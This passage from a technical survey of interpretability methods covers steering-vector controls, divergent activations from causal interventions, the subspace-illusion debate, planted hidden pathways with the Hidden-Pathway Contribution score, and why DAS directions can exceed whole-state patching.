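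However, Luo and colleagues discovered that random signs often leave the concept in. Imagine four pairs with exactly the same difference. If the coin flips only one sign, the average is half the original vector, and scaling it back up restores the original completely. Real differences vary, but they still share a large component. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of their average, the spread of the cosines is roughly

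$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the square root of the average square. The number of pairs doesn't appear, so collecting more of them won't solve the problem. Here $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. All four control directions that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8 to it, so they were close copies. Losing to them says little against the vector. The random control in SteerScope also reuses the concept's own examples after shuffling them, so its cosines would be worth reporting too.

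Across all 960 control directions, the effect rose steadily with similarity to the real vector. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.9 had 97%. Those near −0.88 had about −80%, meaning they made the model more sycophantic. So direction matters, but a vector far from the best direction can still produce most of the effect. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right one.

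Beating random directions also doesn't show that a direction carries only the intended concept. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors for ten AxBench concepts from examples that were about 90% from one topic. The vector based on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction. Its score fell from 0.57 to 0.31, though it would probably still have beaten random directions. Removing the topic's direction raised the score to 0.58.

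### Correcting the user or merely disagreeing

The effect of 4.23 might also come from a model that contradicts everyone, which would pass a test that includes only users who are wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user has the fact wrong and one in which the user has it right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each by its preference between complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations.

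In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like disagreeing with the user in general than correcting facts. The exception was Qwen when scored by its preference between answers.

The researchers then let the models write freely and had three people rate the answers. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right, even though its logit results had been poor. Qwen's logits had shifted a lot, but its rate rose by less than 2 points in the first case and didn't change in the second. The raters agreed almost perfectly, although the answers were at most 64 tokens long and covered only 64 facts. The automatic judge scored 0.56 for matching the raters' labels (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect).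 The researchers had required 0.80, so they did not use its ratings to confirm any claim.

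## Interventions that push activations outside their natural range

Interventions often create activation vectors that no ordinary input produces. These vectors can lead to the expected answer through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Extra prompts are less help here than in the case of Luo and colleagues, who could distinguish correcting the user from merely disagreeing by adding prompts on which the user was right.

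Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc to show how an intervention can combine coordinate values that each occur on ordinary inputs but never occur together. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One input lies on the right-hand edge, at $c + (r, 0)$, and another on the top edge, at $c + (0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand input with the second coordinate of the top input gives $c + (r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge.

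Grant and colleagues prove that if a model's ordinary activations fill a convex shape, patching values from one activation into another can produce a point outside that shape, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They call such a departure from the model's ordinary representations "divergence."

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Suppose the next layer multiplies the representation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ from the nullspace of $W$, meaning that $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the intervention. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to the sign of a number, changing that number from 2 to 7 doesn't affect the layer's output.

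Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or small circuit that stays inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

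The network answers "class A" if the units sum to more than zero. The class A representations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B ones are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Representation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
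| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the answer as intended on both B inputs. On the first, the change comes entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive on all four ordinary inputs. On the second, it comes through $u_1$, which the network also uses for class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes.

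Grant and colleagues point out that the first success disappears if the edited vector is projected onto the region between the two class A representations. The same projection also removes the second success, so the disappearance alone doesn't prove that a hidden pathway was responsible for the first. The projection moves both edited vectors to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive.

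A hidden pathway can also change the model's behaviour later, in a context that was not tested. In an extended version of the example, the active $u_3$ also raises the score of a third class, C, and that score depends partly on a value supplied by the context. The edited model switches from A to C once that value exceeds 0.75, whereas on an ordinary input the value would have to exceed 1.25. If every test context has a value below 0.75, the tests will miss this change. Grant and colleagues call it a dormant behavioural change, and note that ruling it out would mean testing every possible context.

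Pushing activations outside their natural range can make an edit work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. This is acceptable if a researcher claims only that the edit can control the output, but not if they claim that the model itself uses the edited direction to reach its answer.

### Measuring the distance from ordinary activations

Most measures compare an edited vector $v$ with a sample of ordinary ones, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$:

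- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from $v$ to the closest $x_i$.
- Local PCA distance allows for gaps in the sample. It fits a flat surface through the neighbours of each $x_i$, using the directions that explain at least 95% of their variance, and measures how far $v$ lies off the surface. With $P_i$ as the projection onto those directions, the distance is $\min_i \lVert (I - P_i)(v - x_i) \rVert$.
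- Local linear reconstruction error is the distance from $v$ to the best weighted mix of its nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1.
- Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each $x_i$ and adds up their heights at $v$. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so unusual vectors score higher.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest average distance that the points in one set of vectors must move to form another set. If the ordinary values are 0 and 2 and the edited ones are 1 and 3, each point moves by 1, so the EMD is 1. Two samples of ordinary activations also differ a little, so the EMD between edited and ordinary activations should be compared with the EMD between two ordinary samples. EMD also ignores which input each vector belongs to, so an intervention that shuffled representations among inputs could have an EMD of zero.

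Grant and colleagues measured EMD for three methods: adding mean-difference vectors to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, passing activations from the same model through an SAE, and running Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of its subspace, on a 7-billion-parameter model. In all three cases, the EMD between the altered and ordinary vectors was above the baseline. Encoding and decoding activations with the SAE caused divergence even though nobody had edited a feature. These results show that divergence is common, but not how often it is pernicious.

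### The counterfactual latent loss

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the loss that trains DAS. Suppose a swap should produce a representation with the country from one input and the language from another. They collect ordinary representations that already have that combination and average them. The result, $h_{CL}$, is the counterfactual latent vector, and the extra loss penalises the distance between it and the patched vector $\hat{h}$:

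$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}) \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{DAS} + \epsilon L_{CL}$$

In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ lowered the EMD without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The task's data contained few examples with the right combination of values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate an example for each intervention. Generating examples would be impossible for combinations that no real input has.

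They also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces holding the variables and replaces the usual DAS loss. They tested it on artificial vectors with two meaningful features, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. EMD along the two features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes spaced differently from those in training. Across 30 trained alignments, differences in EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these unfamiliar classes. The 30 alignments were trained with three different losses, so part of that relationship may reflect the choice of loss rather than divergence itself.

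The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't rule it out, and that they have no general method for telling harmless from pernicious divergence.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gave an earlier example of pernicious divergence. It showed that a learned direction can seem to hold a variable by combining two parts, neither of which would work alone. The disconnected part varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The dormant part could change the output, but ordinary inputs never change it.

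Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first is disconnected from the output (its weight is 0) and the second is dormant (its value is always 0).

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third unit unchanged. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as from patching the third unit. The difference in the first unit now affects the output through the second unit, which is always zero on ordinary inputs.

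MLP layers have many disconnected dimensions, which are directions in which changing the hidden activations doesn't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions, or three quarters, are disconnected.

To test for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch along what remains. If the remainder has a similar effect, that is evidence against an illusion. If most of the effect disappears, the remainder was dormant. They tried this on indirect object identification (IOI), using DAS to find a direction for whether the giver's name comes first or second. They measured the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), which is 1 minus the logit difference after the patch divided by the one before it. A score of 0% means no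 change, 100% means the two names have equal logits, and anything higher means the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What they patched in GPT-2 small | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the layer 8 residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
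| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. This fits the circuit Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand, in which attention heads pass the name's position through the residual stream and the MLP contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in every MLP layer that lies between two components when one passes a feature to the other through the residual stream. They also connect the illusion to fact editing, because patching along one direction has roughly the same effect as a small, simple change to the layer's weights. An edit can therefore add a new fact through a dormant pathway, which would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

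### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of DAS, object to the name "interpretability illusion". They agree that such directions are common in MLP layers, but think the directions reflect how networks arrange information and that a good method should find them.

They argue that the test also rejects good directions. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The component of this direction that does not affect the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the remainder raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the effect.

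That drop comes from leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line the remainder spans, which means scaling it back up to length 1. In this example, rescaling restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss worse. The illusory direction also passes the test when the remainder is rescaled. This output layer responds to only one direction, so the remainder points the same way whichever direction the researcher starts with. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

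Ordinary inputs often move a layer's activations partly in directions that the next layer ignores, and a direction that tracks a real variable may include some of that movement. Finding that the next layer ignores a large part of a direction is therefore not enough to show that the direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are somewhat arbitrary in the copying network, since rotating its hidden units turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. But they argue that in a real model the rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream.

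Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets over 90% right, which they read as a failure to find anything. They show that FLDD can be high even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the other name taking the rest, FLDD is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to the same task, so three that each remove half of the original logit difference would together change the answer. But this direction wouldn't have misled a researcher who required a high IIA before claiming success.

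The second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to return one answer and would probably fail on other facts. When they repeated the IOI experiment, they found nearly the same pattern, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree about what GPT-2 does here, but neither could count how often a successful patch relies on a hidden pathway, because nobody knows which pathway each successful patch actually uses.

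### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to real models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

Each planted unit watches one direction $u$ in the input to a later MLP layer, $\tilde{x}$, and computes

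$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ past the threshold switches it on. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, of four kinds:

- Silent pathways are new units that push directly towards an output token.
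- Hijacked pathways add their signal to one existing neuron with a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one so that it never leaves its usual range. Only the combination of values is unusual.

After each intervention, they switched the pathways off and checked the answer again. If the intervention had succeeded but the answer now flipped back, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. For example, suppose a patch should make the model say "she". If the logit difference in favour of "she" is 2.0 with the pathways on and −0.5 with them off, the patch succeeded only because of the planted units.

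They did this for 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The configurations differed in model, task, site, kind of pathway and random seed, and some used unmodified models for comparison. The interventions included whole-state patching, mean differences and several versions of DAS.

### Why distance at the site fails

Liu and Chen then tested whether various scores could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, suppose the score is distance from ordinary activations, and two wrong-mechanism successes score 2 and 5 while three genuine ones score 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in only two of the six possible pairs (5 against 3 and 5 against 4), so AUROC is $2/6 \approx 0.33$, worse than guessing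 (0.5).

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance at the site scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, because successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking disturbance may be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Reversing the score wouldn't make it reliable, because it was near chance on the agreement task in the two Pythia models, between 0.47 and 0.62.

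Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't help among successful interventions, the ones researchers base their claims on. It looks more useful if failed interventions are included. When the task was to find all interventions in which the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, it scored 0.56 to 0.84 on GPT-2.

Two other scores were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which counts a move as larger if ordinary activations vary little in that direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. The other score, proposed by Grant and colleagues, isolates the part of an edited vector that lies outside the ordinary range, adds it to other ordinary activations and checks whether their outputs change. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

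Some recent software still relies on distance at the site. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance and labels them harmless if their effect was small or pernicious if it was large. A patch that works through the model's own mechanism can also have a large effect, so this rule can label a valid patch pernicious. It can also miss a hidden pathway whose trigger lies close to ordinary activations. Nadaf released the library before these results and calls the check "a partial mitigation, not a solution".

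### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose looking at the layers after the intervention instead. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), works like this:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer, such as "he" or "she".
2. For each later MLP neuron, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of its values for each answer.
3. Make the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$.
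4. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer, and note the new logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}_\Pi$.

The score is the loss of support for the answer, as a share of the model's typical margin:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median } |\mathrm{LD}| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

HPC is $(2 + 1)/4 = 0.75$ if a patch favours "she" by 2, the restricted run favours "he" by 1 and the typical margin is 4. Harmless divergence that the later layers ignore gives a score of 0, because the restriction has nothing to change.

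The table gives AUROC among successful interventions. The first two score columns show the lowest and highest results across pathway types. "Visible" covers silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, which push at least some individual neurons outside their usual range.

| Model and task | Nearest neighbour, all kinds | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | Local HPC, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
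| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

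HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways in every model, partly because of how the test is constructed. A silent unit's usual range is exactly zero, so restricting the unit to that range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat visible pathways as a sanity check and in-range pathways as the informative test.

On in-range pathways, HPC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, because every neuron already stays within its range and the restriction removes little. The local version is meant to detect unusual combinations. Before limiting the neurons, it projects each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ordinary activations with the same answer. This helped on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but the results on the gender task were near chance in GPT-2 and Qwen.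 Liu and Chen leave this as an open problem.

The scores in the table are averages over configurations, and individual results are less stable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Pooling all the GPT-2 gender results also lowered HPC's scores on visible pathways, to between 0.68 and 0.77.

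### What DAS does when a hidden pathway exists

DAS is trained only on the model's output, so nothing in its training favors the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained one-dimensional DAS on models with visible pathways and measured how many of its successes were pathway-dominated, meaning the planted units supplied more than half of the decision margin. They also trained a restricted version that couldn't use the 32 directions of greatest variation at the site or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the real signal, the restricted version should fail.

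| Model | DAS, gender: pathway-dominated | DAS, agreement: pathway-dominated | Restricted DAS, gender: success rate | Restricted DAS, gender: pathway-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | 100% |

On the gender task, nearly all of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted units. DAS succeeded on about 90% of the gender examples in GPT-2, which a researcher could easily have taken as strong evidence about the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, DAS made little use of the planted pathways in GPT-2 but used them more in the larger models. It relied much less on in-range pathways, with shares of 6% to 25% on the gender task.

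These percentages partly reflect how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. They set the strength of the visible pathways so that passing the threshold by one standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3. Fewer solutions would presumably have used a weaker pathway.

One remedy tested on GPT-2 adds a penalty to the DAS loss when activations in later layers move away from ordinary ones. On the gender task, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining gender successes were still pathway-dominated.

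### Unmodified models

Because planted pathways can't show how often hidden pathways arise naturally, Liu and Chen also ran ordinary interventions on the unmodified models, adding the IOI task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the usual range supplied more than a typical margin. For whole-state patching, mean differences and unrestricted DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task.

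Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B gave a similar result. When it excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen consider this consistent with a real signal that extends beyond the excluded directions, rather than a hidden pathway.

Qwen was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1. All of them involved the final token and relied on normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and because later layers may distort the score by compensating when the test restricts a neuron.

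The low counts elsewhere do not rule out wrong-mechanism successes there, because the test can miss pathways that keep activations in range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, and only every second layer in the two largest models, so it would miss a hidden pathway that ran through attention or another token.

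## Learned interventions that score higher than copying the whole state

In published results, copying a single direction of a vector from one run into another often scores higher than copying the entire vector, even though the entire vector includes everything that direction carries. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that encodes whether a text is positive or negative. They used short film reviews ending in "This movie is", which the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". In Pythia-1.4B, copying a direction learned by DAS closed 109.8% of the gap in logit difference between the two kinds of review, while copying the whole state at the same site closes 100%. A probe's direction closed 71.1%, the difference in means 73.9% and a random direction 0.4%.

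The same thing happens on CausalGym, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In the IOI experiment by Makelov and colleagues, intervening on the residual-stream direction they considered faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the whole vector lowered it by 123.6%.

Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction represents the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether the extra effect of DAS, compared with copying the whole state, comes from the network or from how DAS is trained.

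### The total effect

They measure the output by $z$, the logit difference in favour of the source input's next word over the base input's. The total effect is how far $z$ moves when the whole input changes from base to source:

$$T = z(\text{source}) - z(\text{base})$$

Suppose $z$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If $z$ is −2 for "The author near the senators" and 3 for "The authors near the senators", the difference $T$ is 5. A patch that moves $z$ from −2 to 8 has an effect of 10, or $2T$.

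Whole-state patching can reproduce $T$ exactly. The next-word logits depend only on the vector at the last position after the last layer, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the readout, so copying that vector gives the source run's output. Copying every position of one layer also gives that output if the two sentences have the same length. Tigges and colleagues' code patched the sentiment direction at every position of a layer, so 100% is the exact reference for their score.

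Copying the state at one position may not give $T$, because later layers also use the states at other positions, which still have their base values. In one film review, copying only the adjective's state or only the verb's state at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. At such a site, the reference is $G$, the measured effect of copying the whole state there.

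An effect above $T$ at the readout therefore makes the model favour "are" more strongly than it does when it actually reads "authors".

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base vectors at a site, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ there, which gives the change in $z$ for a small move in any direction. To first order, meaning that we ignore how the gradient changes along the way, copying the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

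$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each part add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates. The input changes the state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the concept lies along the first coordinate. The output depends equally on both coordinates, with $w = (1, 1)$.

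| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the concept, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The part perpendicular to the best direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. Patching along it moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which affects the output but never changes with the input. Copying the whole state also adds the rest of $\Delta$, which moves the state back by the same amount. The direction with the largest effect therefore describes the concept less well than (1, 0), because part of it has nothing to do with the concept.

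If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the concept at this site, and copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes still has an effect of 0.5. This is the subspace illusion, with the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

How large the excess can get depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. The effect of the whole is $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$. The best direction is at an angle of $\theta/2$ to both vectors, so its effect is $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos^2(\theta/2)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

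$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The ratio is 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. The formula applies to a single pair of inputs, and also to the average over many pairs if they all share one gradient direction. This is nearly the case at the readout when every pair contrasts the same two words.

On such tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. Most of the change in the final vector when the input changes therefore has no effect on the choice between the two words, so a single direction can score much higher than copying the whole state. They calculated the angle from the training pairs before training any direction, and it predicted the largest effect of a single direction on the test pairs to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. The exception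 was Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits before turning them into probabilities.

### Changing only the objective

The usual DAS loss keeps falling until the source's word has a probability of 1, but the model itself rarely gives a word a probability that high. For example, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% on IOI. Copying the whole state at the readout would leave that average unchanged, but training would still favor any direction that raised it. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking. Tigges and colleagues used another such objective, the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

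A target-aimed objective is lowest when the patch has a chosen effect. One example is the squared error $(e_i - T_i)^2$, which penalises the patch if its effect $e_i$ on pair $i$ is smaller or larger than the total effect $T_i$ for that pair. CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues published in 2026, similarly trains the patch to make the model's probabilities for all next words match those of the source run. It measures the mismatch between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS because they thought that objectives that maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting.

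The third group consists of methods that find a direction without using the patch's effect, such as the difference in means and probes. If all pairs change the state along the same line and share one gradient direction, patching along either the difference in means or the gradient has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state. Only directions that mix the two have a larger effect, and only an objective that rewards a larger effect would favor them.

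Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included CausalGym, RAVEL, IOI and film reviews. For each task and model, they trained one direction at the readout with each objective, using the same three random starting points.

With the usual loss, DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases in which some single direction could. Its median effect ranged from $1.64T$ to $3.00T$ across models. With the squared error, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3%. With CDAS, the median effect was between $0.91T$ and $1.06T$, but individual cases ranged from $-0.15T$ to $1.95T$ because matching the probabilities of all words doesn't determine the difference between two of them. Only the objective differed between these runs, so most of the excess is hard to attribute to the network.

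The exceptions also fit the explanation. Nearly all of the 28 cases in which DAS failed to exceed $T$ came from tasks where the base sentence calls for "ever", a word that the models gave a probability of less than 1%. Lowering the logit of "ever" further would have raised $z$, but it would hardly have changed the probability of the source's word, so it would hardly have reduced the loss.

The excess could be legitimate if the vector also carries a second variable that pushes the output the other way. A direction that leaves out that variable would rightly have a larger effect than copying the whole vector. The second variable might be the noun itself, because CausalGym's agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. The median effect of DAS was $1.20T$ to $2.14T$ across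 models, almost the same as on the original pairs, and changing only the noun had an average effect of zero. These results rule out the noun as the second variable, but not some other feature that always accompanies plurals.

Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. DAS still exceeded $T$ on held-out IOI templates in every model tested, and on RAVEL's test prompts in 223 of 224 cases. This happens because a shift that all inputs share carries over to new inputs. The excess also remained when DAS was given up to 64 dimensions instead of one.

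### Sites where copying the whole state does nothing

Most interpretability claims concern sites earlier in the network, where the reference $G$ has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in the six smallest models at 18,221 sites, each being one part of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites, or 90%.

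A variable might be spread over two parts of a sentence, so copying one part alone could underestimate what it contributes. $G^*$ is meant to account for this. It is the larger of the effect of copying the site alone and the effect the site adds when copied together with one other part of the same layer. DAS still scored significantly higher than $G^*$ at 15,998 sites.

At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even by this more generous measure. Directions trained to reproduce the source's output nevertheless had an effect at most of them:

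| Objective | Median effect at the readout | Sites with an effect, out of the 4,630 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | $1.64T$ to $3.00T$ | 4,300 |
| Squared error aimed at $T$ | About $T$ | 4,354 |
| CDAS | $0.91T$ to $1.06T$ | 3,720 |

The usual loss mostly had small effects at these sites, with a median of $0.04T$, but one in ten was above $0.43T$. Aiming at a target doesn't help here because a site that contributes nothing should have an effect of zero, but both the squared error and CDAS push it towards the full effect of the source input.

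When Tanyel and Ayvaz used $G$ as the target of the squared error instead, the effect of the learned direction closely followed $G$ across sites. This shows that the size of a learned effect depends on the target the researcher chooses. It doesn't show that the direction is the right one, since the match is partly expected from training towards $G$. They also got a larger effect than whole-state patching without training anything. Summed over sites, the difference in means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching and the average gradient had 0.93 times, while the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times.

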